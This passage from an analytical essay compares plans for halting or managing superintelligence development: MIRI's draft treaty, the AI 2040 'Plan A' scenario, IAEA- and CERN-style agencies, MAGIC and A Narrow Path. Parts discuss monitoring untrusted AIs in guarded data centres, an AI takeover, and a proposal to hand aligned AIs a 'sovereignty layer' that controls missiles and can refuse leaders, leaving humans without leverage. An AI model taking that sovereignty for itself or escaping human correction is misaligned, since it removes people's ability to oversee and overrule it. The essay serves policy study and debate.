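MIRI deliberately left open how AI development should continue. In the notes to the earlier version, it explains that a broader treaty could commit its members to a shared vision, but that agreeing on one seemed "an extra difficult step" and leaders could negotiate about it separately. This is much like Krueger's burning house argument, applied to governments.

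*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that a halt could not last forever, because researchers would eventually find more efficient methods or somebody would get round the ban. It adds that the halt shouldn't last forever, because humanity's descendants deserve to explore the stars. It proposes using the time to raise human intelligence with biotechnology, until researchers are good enough to get superintelligence right at the first attempt. But the draft agreement does not mention enhancing human intelligence, so it gives nobody the job of paying for the research or deciding who gets enhanced. The book's website says only that whose values a superintelligence should follow is "a thorny question" and that the halt is needed whatever the answer.

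### The six questions, asked twice

| Question | During the halt | After the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds authority? | The United States and China, through the Council | Nobody named |
| How do the parties settle disagreements? | Five days to answer a complaint, then the Council decides; no way to settle a dispute between the founders | No answer |
| Who enforces the rules, and with what? | National agencies, the technical body, intelligence services and armed forces; Council members pay the common budget | Unspecified "mechanisms" |
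| What keeps it in place? | Access to chips for members, vetoes, the threat of force | No answer |
| When does it end, and who decides? | Possible conditions in the commentary; in effect, both founders | No answer |
| What if an assumption fails? | Tests of new models, adjustable limits, reviews every three years | No answer |

On paper, the draft answers four of the questions for the halt and partly answers those about disputes and endings, which is more than any other pause proposal does. For the period afterwards it answers none of them, beyond a hint that AI development should happen in one monitored project. Barnett and Scher had listed what a successful end state looks like as an open research question for each of their scenarios, including the halt they favoured. The draft came six months later and leaves that question open.

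### Does the draft have an exit plan?

People who agree on most of this have argued online about whether the missing part matters. One supporter of Plan A, a managed slowdown in which some development continues under control, argued that MIRI's draft has no good exit plan, mainly because it bans so much research. Alignment researchers learn from experiments on capable models and can use those models as assistants, so a halt that forbids better models may also slow the work that is supposed to end the halt.

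A defender of the draft replied that it does provide for an exit, because it sets up a governing body that can change the rules. Once researchers produce convincing evidence that a system is safe, the body can make a judgment. The defender thought anything more specific would be make-believe, and that it makes more sense to leave the decision to successors who will know more. The defender also thought researchers who needed more compute for an important experiment could ask the body for it. The critic answered that if the body starts approving development, the world is back in something like Plan A.

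The defender is right that nobody in 2025 could have written down what evidence should persuade a government in 2045 that a superintelligence is safe, and a treaty that tried would probably have picked the wrong test. But who judges the evidence, by what vote, and whether the other signatories have a say can be decided without knowing anything about future alignment research. Under the draft, the judges would by default be whoever governs in Washington and Beijing at the time, each with a veto and a strong interest in who would control the superintelligence.

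The successors will know more only if somebody pays for the research. The earlier version let states contribute voluntarily to alignment work through the agency. The November draft drops that provision, and none of its planned technical divisions is responsible for alignment. Governments could fund the research nationally, and Stage Five assumes they will.

Both sides worried about how long the halt would hold. The critic reported taking part in several wargames of similar regimes, which often broke down, though some measures could make leaving harder. The results of such exercises depend heavily on who plays and who writes the scenario, and the critic gave no numbers, so we can't use them to estimate the yearly chance of breakdown. Still, if such regimes often break down, it is risky to put off deciding how the halt should end, because the successors may never get the chance to meet and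 weigh the evidence calmly. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence first. Leaders who cancelled the agreement would end the halt whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

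## The AI 2040 plan: a managed slowdown described year by year

MIRI's outline covers the safe building of superintelligence in one sentence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, spent most of a year working out that stage and the decade before it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Their plan, published in July 2026, probably describes success in more detail than any other AI strategy. It is a story that runs to 2040 and then into space, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics.

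*AI 2040* has six named authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends badly. They call the new scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction, and they put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised, Kokotajlo gave a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

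In the story, American leaders make only good choices, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains this rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The rule makes the story a more useful test than one in which everybody is wise, but readers can't always tell which events the authors expect and which they only hope for. Richard Ngo, who criticised the plan while the team was drafting it, made this complaint under the title "Selective Optimism", according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

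### From a deal in 2029 to a halt in the 2030s

AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president makes a deal with China. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They also track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is running. The team estimates that governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at a few billion dollars.

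AI 2040 expects China to agree because it shares some American fears about AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced deal that keeps the two countries level. A critic replied that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that a lag of about eight months in AI threatens it. The AI 2040 team conceded that this would weaken China's motive but said it would strengthen America's, since the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal.

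Up to this point the plan resembles the MIRI agreement, but it lets companies keep training better models. The governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. Other countries accept the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, though their influence falls short of a vote.

Companies must also publish their training code and algorithms, while the finished models and most of the data stay secret. This lets outsiders check whether a company is doing something dangerous or giving its AIs hidden loyalties, and it lets smaller companies and other countries catch up. It also helps covert projects running in secret data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that such projects could use about 38% of all progress under this rule, compared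 with 7% if inspectors worked in isolation and published almost nothing. But openness would give the outside world about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, while isolation would give it almost none.

In the mid-2030s the governments halt AI progress at about the level of the best human experts. Companies keep these AIs inside closely guarded data centres and monitor what they do, so that people can get useful work from them without fully trusting them. The AIs then work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs working at a hundred times human speed might need only a few years.

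*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, supplies the dates for truth-seeking AIs and lie detectors in this timetable.

| Year in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| 2031 | The two presidents argue over a new training method and ban it |
| 2033 | Every American starts to receive a dividend of $25,000 a year; companies come under pressure to train "truthseeking" AIs |
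| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million a year |
| Mid-2030s | Progress halts near the level of the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work |
| 2037 | AI lie detectors become reliable |
| 2040 | Aligned AIs receive the "sovereignty layer" of government; an intelligence explosion follows |

The dividend replaces wages once AIs can do most office work. Its value follows the world's stock of computing power, and the dollar figures account for a steep fall in the price of most goods. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by trading compute permits. Uneven growth would be dangerous in itself. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be about nine times larger after ten years (2.5¹⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). So the two governments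 confine the new factories and robots to special economic zones that both can monitor.

Voters also have a reason to keep supporting the deal, because they get rich while it lasts. Many readers find these growth rates hard to believe. Zvi agrees that they are optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. It might, since fewer people would lose their jobs, but governments would have less to offer voters and smaller countries in return for their patience.

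### Handing over the sovereignty layer

Around 2040, when researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. Presidents and party leaders still make day-to-day policy, but an aligned AI controls the missiles and refuses to go along if a leader attempts a coup or orders an unprovoked nuclear attack. AI 2040 proposes this because the dangers that remain by then, such as a broken deal, a secret project or a nuclear war, come from people.

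The handover also removes the need to hurry. In the story, an intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the narrative. If the AIs thought they needed until 2100 to be sure of building superintelligence safely, he would give them until then.

This is an end state with a division of authority and a means of enforcement. Neither MIRI's draft nor the American bills offer anything comparable for a world with superintelligence. It is vaguest about the boundary between the two layers. A president who postpones an election during an emergency might be making policy or staging a coup, and the AIs would have to decide which. Alexander doesn't say how people could overrule the AIs or take the missiles back. Zvi remarks that humans have no leverage after the handover, so whether they cooperate no longer matters.

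Katzke and Bullock's AI Leviathan raised the same worry about making an early mistake permanent. Plan A reduces that risk somewhat by spreading power among the AIs of several countries. Alexander expects each country either to give its AIs its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle their conflicts through bargaining that humans couldn't follow. Spreading power protects people better against one badly made AI than against a flaw that all the AIs share, and a shared flaw is quite possible if every company trains with the same published methods.

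The halt would therefore end only once there was near-certainty about alignment, and Kokotajlo would let it continue indefinitely if nobody reached that point. But American and Chinese regulators could disagree about whether the same evidence was good enough. Ngo wanted a slower handover than the one in the story, and according to Zvi, the authors would prefer that too.

### Who gets the galaxies

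In the plan, after 2040, superintelligences solve the philosophical problems that have solutions and advise human governments on settling space. The team moved this material into an epilogue and a supplement because, Alexander says, they feared that policymakers in Washington would find auctioning galaxies too strange.

The epilogue gives people universal rights and tradable claims on distant resources. Because people can exchange the claims for property on Earth, those who were rich before the transition could end up owning much of the universe. One version reserves 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. Another hands out 10% at the start, 10% after a century and 10% after a thousand years, so that later generations can correct mistakes. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a suggestion in the supplement to enforce property rights so far away by imposing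 conditions on the probes people send out to colonise space.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that galaxies are not luxury goods, because a being that runs on energy can live roughly in proportion to how much energy it owns. Somebody with one galaxy might live a thousandth as long as somebody with a thousand. The essay compares tradable claims to the vouchers for state companies that Russians received in the 1990s, which many of them sold cheaply to a few buyers. It suggests banning the sale of shares, as most countries ban the sale of organs.

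A co-author of *AI 2040* wrote in a discussion of the scenario that the epilogue's concrete solutions are illustrations, and that in practice people should mostly leave these problems to the AIs. But expectations about how the galaxies will be divided could affect the slowdown itself, as the supplement acknowledges. If people believe that bargaining power in 2040 will determine who owns the universe, they will spend the 2030s competing for that power instead of cooperating on safety.

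### Why the authors would not simply wait

Supporters of a long moratorium could accept everything up to the halt and then ask for fifty more years. The authors think such a wait would be dangerous, mainly because the deal might not last. Alexander cites New START and the Iran nuclear deal as warnings. A member of the team estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk is constant, it is about 6.7% a year, which gives the deal a one in four chance of lasting twenty years intact and a one in eight chance of lasting thirty.

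A secret project would also get closer to success every year. The team calculates that a government that hid 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. One author's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert only about 0.5% of world compute. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force everyone else to hurry.

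Better chips and algorithms would also undermine both the inspections and MIRI's limits once a university laboratory could train a dangerous model. Alexander also counts the dangers of going without AI, as in the 2023 debate on pausing. He thinks this consideration allows a longer wait than the others, though still decades rather than centuries.

*Five counterintuitive insights* also argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than what people do with it. A long slowdown before the invention of the transformer would have been largely wasted, because researchers would have been studying the wrong kind of AI. Its co-author gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if they only cap compute for ten years, and 20% if they don't slow down. Most people doubt that governments would carry out Plan A that well.

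AI 2040 rejects a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, but its authors are less sure about this. In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A commenter suggested using the extra decades to raise human intelligence, as MIRI's researchers propose. The author replied that substantially raising the whole world's intelligence would almost certainly take more than thirty years, and that the first enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

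Nate Soares of MIRI has the opposite worry about Plan A, that people working with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He still called the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He hopes that trying it would produce enough evidence of danger to make leaders switch to a shutdown.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A lets the world's stock of chips keep growing throughout the slowdown. It favors this over progress through better algorithms, because governments can guard a building full of chips but can't make researchers forget an idea. Plentiful chips also let companies accept a "safety tax" by using methods that are less efficient but easier to supervise. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning in words may need more computing power than one that reasons in a form people can't read.

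All those chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed, so the plan arranges for their destruction. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the fear of sabotage deters everyone from trying. The methods range from espionage and cyberattacks to bombing data centres, as DatacenterDynamics reported in *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

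In Plan A, the two governments deliberately make sabotage even easier, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving coded permission from the rival government. If the United States breaks the deal, China withholds permission and destroys the data centres in Mongolia. The Americans could also destroy them as they left, to stop China from capturing them. The United States would then withhold permission from China's chips and destroy the data centres in Canada.

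Both countries would keep some chips in "cold storage", in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal. By 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would have 35% of the world's active compute and China 20%, but 80% and 8% of the stored compute. Destroying all the active compute would take China from just over half of America's level to a tenth of it. This might deter China from breaking the deal, but it also gives China a strong reason not to carry out the threatened destruction if the United States breaks the deal.

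Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations, although both have interests of their own. Kyle Corbitt, another reader, couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there mainly because the United States could easily bomb them. Zvi doesn't think this part of the plan is especially hard as long as the hosts get enough money. But the data centres would have to stay for years, and a host that changed its mind after an election could end the arrangement even if neither superpower cheated.

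### How fast a collapse would be

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study and guide it. The tinder is the growing stock of chips. He uses the team's own figures to calculate how much faster the fire would spread. From 2030 to the start of 2033, compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or about a hundredfold in three years (10^2.1). One more year at that rate and six years at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year add nearly another hundredfold by 2040 (10^1.9).

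The team estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. With two tenfold increases by 2033 and four by 2040, an explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 625 times faster in 2040.

| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
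| 2033 | about 100× | 5² = 25× | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000× | 5⁴ = 625× | about 14 hours |

Davidson rounds the last speed-up to 600 and describes an explosion that takes a single day. The 2040 figure is rough, because the team expects compute to grow by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2034, and that range alone puts the speed-up anywhere between about 240 and 1,600. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the explosion would take about three weeks. Even three weeks would give governments very little time to detect a violation, agree on what it means and respond.

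Banned algorithms would add to the danger. Companies must publish new algorithms even when regulators forbid their use, so a government that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden ones almost at once. As other companies and countries caught up, more of them could set off a fast explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the plan. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster hardly changes the risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could create the disaster it was designed to prevent. Davidson finds the basic logic of Plan A sound but cautions that AI 2040 may be wrong about how dangerous AI would be without the plan.

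### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The team knew about the problem before publication, partly because Davidson raised it in comments on a draft. Its answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the data centres quickly enough, especially if the violator had prepared to copy its models elsewhere. A third power makes enforcement harder. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

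He worries most about whether governments would choose to act. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because it expects Russia to strike back. Plan A requires China to destroy American data centres, but by the same reasoning China wouldn't, because the United States would then destroy China's.

If the United States secretly started an intelligence explosion and China found out, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Destruction would be enormously expensive because it would have to include the chip factories and robots that could rebuild everything, and by the late 2030s those would be most of the economy. It also wouldn't help China win a race, given how the stored chips are divided. China would do it only if its leaders still firmly believed that a fast explosion might kill everyone. Davidson points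 out that presidents change and that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the physical economy would be far greater.

He suggests that governments could program highly reliable AIs to bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without asking a human. This would make the threat credible, but it would also give AIs a large part of the sovereignty layer years before anyone had shown them to be aligned. A violation is also harder to recognise than a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that nuclear deterrence would work much less well if the only sign of an attack were a panel of quarrelsome experts who thought one might have started.

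Davidson's main alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. This would stop the buildup of computing power that could fuel a sudden jump in capabilities. But more efficient AIs may be harder to supervise, for instance because they no longer reason in readable words, and algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start with software. If that proved too risky, governments could still switch to building more data centres, whereas switching from hardware to software would require them to destroy very valuable ones.

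This is a good argument for a slow start on chips, provided governments could keep software progress slow. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a supporter of a similar approach guessed that restricting compute while tolerating some algorithmic progress might gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that this variant is one of about five plans that can compete with the scenario's own.

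Davidson also worries that the plan would bring China almost level with the United States in chips and algorithms. If the deal then broke down and nobody destroyed anything, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. He fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a global dictatorship, though he thinks the plan raises this risk by less than it reduces the risk of an AI takeover.

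### Who decides a dispute

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A contains only half of an agreement. The plan describes in detail how each government could see and destroy the other's compute, but barely describes how they would decide what to allow. The critic's main example is a dispute that the plan sets in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method because they can test a model only before its release, while Chinese regulators see no problem. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after some shouting and threats Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

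AI 2040 describes the general rule as a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic replies that international agreements exist to limit that kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is meant to do. Without such a procedure, a disagreement over a training method could escalate until somebody threatened to destroy a large part of the world economy. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The plan also gives no reason to expect the powerful to choose wisely, although in the story they usually do.

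A member of the team answered that they had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design. The team member argued that even without one, open research and mutually assured compute destruction would improve on the status quo, and nations could muddle through case by case. The critic replied that the missing structure could stop governments from signing. Leaders would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite danger from their main rival, which could cripple their economy at any time and for reasons unrelated to AI. China might do this if it decided that its own economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and Chinese leaders might fear that an unstable American president would do it to them.

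Kokotajlo's model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact, planning together while spying on each other. The wartime alliance worked without much trust, but it had a common enemy. It left the future of Germany unsettled, and three years after the victory the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

The team is probably right that improvising under inspection would be better than racing without it. The lack of a procedure therefore doesn't refute the plan, though it does make the 50% estimate of breakdown easier to believe. MIRI's draft has a council and voting rules but can't settle a dispute between its two founders either, so the difficulty may come with any deal between two equals. A default rule would still help, such as keeping a disputed method banned until both governments approve it.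 The more cautious government would then have a veto, which the other might resent, but neither would need to threaten anything while they talked.

The critic also fears surveillance, because the monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to nearly all use of AI at a time when most of the economy runs on it. The plan allows private use only within limits. The team answered that the plan could work with a much larger private share, and that governments can already look inside data centres if they want to. Another commenter thought this missed the problem, because for any plan that protects the public, there is a similar one that gives more power to the governments carrying it out, and they would have every reason to choose that one. The team replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments under public scrutiny would be much better than one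 dictator.

### Room for trial and error

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea of such a comprehensive plan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes nine objections from him, including that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for the uncomfortable trial and error through which societies usually learn. He would keep strict precautions for a few risks, such as biological weapons, and otherwise let people adapt as they go. He adds that researchers learn about a technology by developing it and would know much less about AI today if they had paused at GPT-2, a weak model from 2019.

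The team answers that the opposite is true, because in a race companies would have at most a few months to try out alignment methods before they had to rely on AIs they couldn't control, while Plan A gives them about ten years. Companies would also have to publish their research, so outsiders could learn from it. The team does agree about GPT-2, so it would let AI advance to the level of top human experts before halting.

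Both sides defend experimentation, but with different things. Plan A leaves companies plenty of room to experiment with AIs and regulators some room to experiment with rules, but it leaves much less room to experiment with the deal itself. As one commenter on the team's response observed, compulsory openness is a very large change to make at the outset, and someone could reasonably say that it fixes too much in advance. Data centres in Mongolia would be even harder to undo than compulsory openness.

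Krier also doubts the plan's economics, including growth of 50% in 2032. Much of the disagreement is about how powerful AI will soon become. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and lean towards Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030. He is confident of neither, so he proposes that the two camps agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everybody more willing to slow down. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have already crossed several red lines.

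Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. Starting at home would also answer part of Krier's objection, because if an American law works badly, Congress can repeal it without China's agreement.

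## International agencies and joint AI projects: who would govern the governors

MIRI's draft agreement and *AI 2040* both leave the hardest decisions to the US and Chinese governments. Other proposals would give some of those decisions to a permanent international body. It might inspect AI projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, run a laboratory shared by many states, like the European particle physics centre CERN, or be the only organisation allowed to build the most capable AI. Because these bodies, unlike a pause, are meant to last, their founders have to settle who controls them. That gets harder the more AI development the body does itself.

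### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". They wanted an authority that could inspect any project above a certain capability or amount of computing power, order audits and restrict deployment. Each country would still decide what an AI may say. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported a similar agency that year, as Miotti and Wasil noted in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

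One of the most developed proposals is the International AI Agency in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The agency would grow in five steps, mostly out of existing bodies. Governments would run evaluations of frontier models, then strengthen the international network of AI safety institutes, then agree on safeguards at the AI summits. The agency would then begin monitoring states' compliance, and finally its inspectors would trial audits of data centres. A separate agreement would stop countries without certified rules on frontier AI from importing advanced chips. A government that expelled the inspectors would therefore be unable to import more chips, but would keep those it already had.

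Each of these steps is useful even if the next one never happens. But the most important powers come last, so they won't help if somebody builds superintelligence before step five.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a 35-member board and about 2,500 staff. When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 war. It then gained wider rights of access in countries that agree to them. But the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including the United States and China, don't have to open their weapons programmes to inspection. An AI agency with the same exemption would have no right to inspect AI projects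 in the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

Nuclear inspectors can also gauge danger by weighing plutonium, since the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. AI inspectors could count chips and operations, but nobody has a comparable measure of danger for AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty under which a network of safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. They also report the British institute's warning that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Inspectors could still order a halt when a test goes badly, but they wouldn't learn much from a good result.

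Even a successful inspectorate would settle only how states check one another, and someone else would still build the superintelligence. Belfield proposes that a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs. That partnership would therefore have authority over the most powerful systems.

### A CERN for AI

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council, and the founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. The laboratory has outlasted the Cold War, and probably no government has ever seen it as a threat.

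A CERN for AI would give researchers computing power that no university can afford. It could also concentrate on alignment, a job that MIRI's draft doesn't assign to anyone in particular. But CERN's rules would be hard to copy. Publishing the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make it work) might help someone attack a neighbour, unlike publishing a measurement of the Higgs boson. CERN also has no monopoly, and American physicists have never needed its permission to build an accelerator. If a shared AI laboratory stayed at the frontier, its members would soon have to decide who could use the models, what to keep secret and whether to let anyone compete with them. By then it would be much closer to an exclusive project. A laboratory that did only safety research would avoid these problems, but the world after success would then depend on whoever used the research.

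*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) suggests combining the designs. States would sign a general convention first and add detailed protocols later. These could create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory for very risky AI, and a mechanism for settling disputes. The dispute mechanism would fill a gap in both MIRI's draft and Plan A.

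### One builder, and a ban on everyone else

In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban anyone else from developing it. Companies could keep making narrow systems, and members would share the benefits of the advanced ones. The proposal leaves aside whether governments would agree and what laws they would need.

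*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that MAGIC would also enforce a global cap on computing power, study how to control very powerful AI and prepare for emergencies. MAGIC would then be enforcing a cap from which it was exempt. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a milder conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought it was too soft on the industry, and Congress split it up in 1974. MAGIC's position would be more awkward, because its exemption would become more valuable every year and its own staff would decide how dangerous its work was.

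Some versions also limit how much compute the joint laboratory itself can use. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge that would give the laboratory sole rights above 10^23 operations but bar everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25, which is 250 times the limit for everyone else. In Miotti and Wasil's version, MAGIC's exclusive rights begin at 10^24. A fixed ceiling keeps the laboratory from building superintelligence while the members are still arguing about who should control it, until better algorithms make it possible to build superintelligence with less compute than the ceiling allows.

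David Wood's *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) gives the main reason for preferring one builder to a general ban. If no ban can hold forever, it may be safer for a carefully chosen team to build superintelligence first, under the scrutiny of the world's best safety researchers. Wood still prefers to start with a ban. Even a careful team can lose control of what it builds, and he thinks a ban could last longer than its critics expect, since narrow AIs could help with the monitoring. He would switch to a single builder only if researchers learned to predict what a new system can do before anyone turns it on.

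### Safety, stability and flourishing

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes a ban followed by a joint laboratory. Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport wrote it because they could find no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem.

| Phase | How long | What it creates | What has to be true before the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Safety | Should prevent superintelligence for 20 years | National laws, regulators and licences for training, computing power and applications | Nobody is building AI that people can't control |
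| 1: Stability | No period given | A treaty, a safety commission, a tribunal and a joint laboratory called GUARD | The international system is stable |
| 2: Flourishing | No period given | A science of measuring intelligence, and then transformative AI under human control | Nothing follows it |

The handovers depend on conditions rather than dates, and the four authors don't name anyone in their executive summary to judge whether the conditions hold. The twenty years are how long the Phase 0 measures should work, not the length of a phase, so they set the deadline for putting everything in Phase 1 in place. The measures would have a 90% chance of lasting that long if their chance of breaking down were about 0.5% a year, but only a 54% chance if it were 3%.

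Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* would forbid AIs that improve other AIs, but readers found it hard to tell which systems the ban should cover. To spare ordinary software, it covers only "found systems", those produced by mathematical optimisation. One reader asked whether this didn't include nearly every useful AI, ChatGPT among them. In 2024 the ban would mostly have prevented something that hadn't happened yet, but now it would take away tools that the leading companies use in their research every day. Another reader objected that regulating large data centres does little to stop better algorithms, a weakness MIRI's limits share.

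Phase 1 deserves credit for including a tribunal. The phase is named for stability, but the main support for this in the executive summary is a promise that the measures will produce it "with correct execution". Phase 2 ends with transformative AI "under human control", presumably built by GUARD, since its competitors would be illegal. That phrase rules out control by a machine but doesn't specify which humans would have control, and by then GUARD's board would be a strong candidate.

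### How a laboratory could become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short working note, takes this possibility seriously. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers solve alignment well enough that an AGI does what its developers intend.
2. The first project to build one has to decide what to align it to, and writes this down in a constitution or model specification. Most likely the project's board has the last word whenever the text is unclear or needs changing.
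3. The AGI sets off a large intelligence explosion and soon becomes, or builds, superintelligence.
4. No rival is close behind, and nobody stops the project in time. It can automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.
5. What happens to the world is now up to the board. It may give power back, for example by handing the model to elected leaders, but it can also refuse.

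If all this holds, the project's voting rules and the AI's instructions together form a constitution for the world, though the officials who negotiated them may have thought they were setting up a research programme.

The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. The size of the project's advantage depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project needs outsiders, such as foreign chipmakers, during it. Forethought considers an explosion fairly likely but doesn't claim to know its speed. AI is already speeding up AI research, but that is still a long way from one project surpassing every army in the world.

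If the intelligence explosion is slow, competitors catch up and governments have time to react. The joint project is then a large and expensive agency, and its members should worry more about waste and bureaucracy than about world domination. If several projects succeed at about the same time, the bargain between them matters more than any one project's charter. If alignment fails, the board won't control the AI, however well its voting rules are designed.

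In a race, step 4 is a guess about how far ahead the leader will be, but MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* would make it law through a treaty that forbids rivals. Forethought points out that if a single government got too far ahead, other countries could threaten it with war or with a refusal to supply chip-making equipment. A consortium that contained most of the strong countries and the whole chip supply chain would be much harder to threaten. A joint project therefore removes much of the outside pressure that might have restrained it, and its members have to replace that pressure with internal checks.

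The American government would face a similar problem if it built AGI alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, urges the leaders of such a project to plan its end state from the start. They would need a way to use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, provoking retaliation, or violating their adversaries' sovereignty. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and accepts that it may be impossible, in which case she would turn to diplomacy.

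### Fifty-two per cent of the votes

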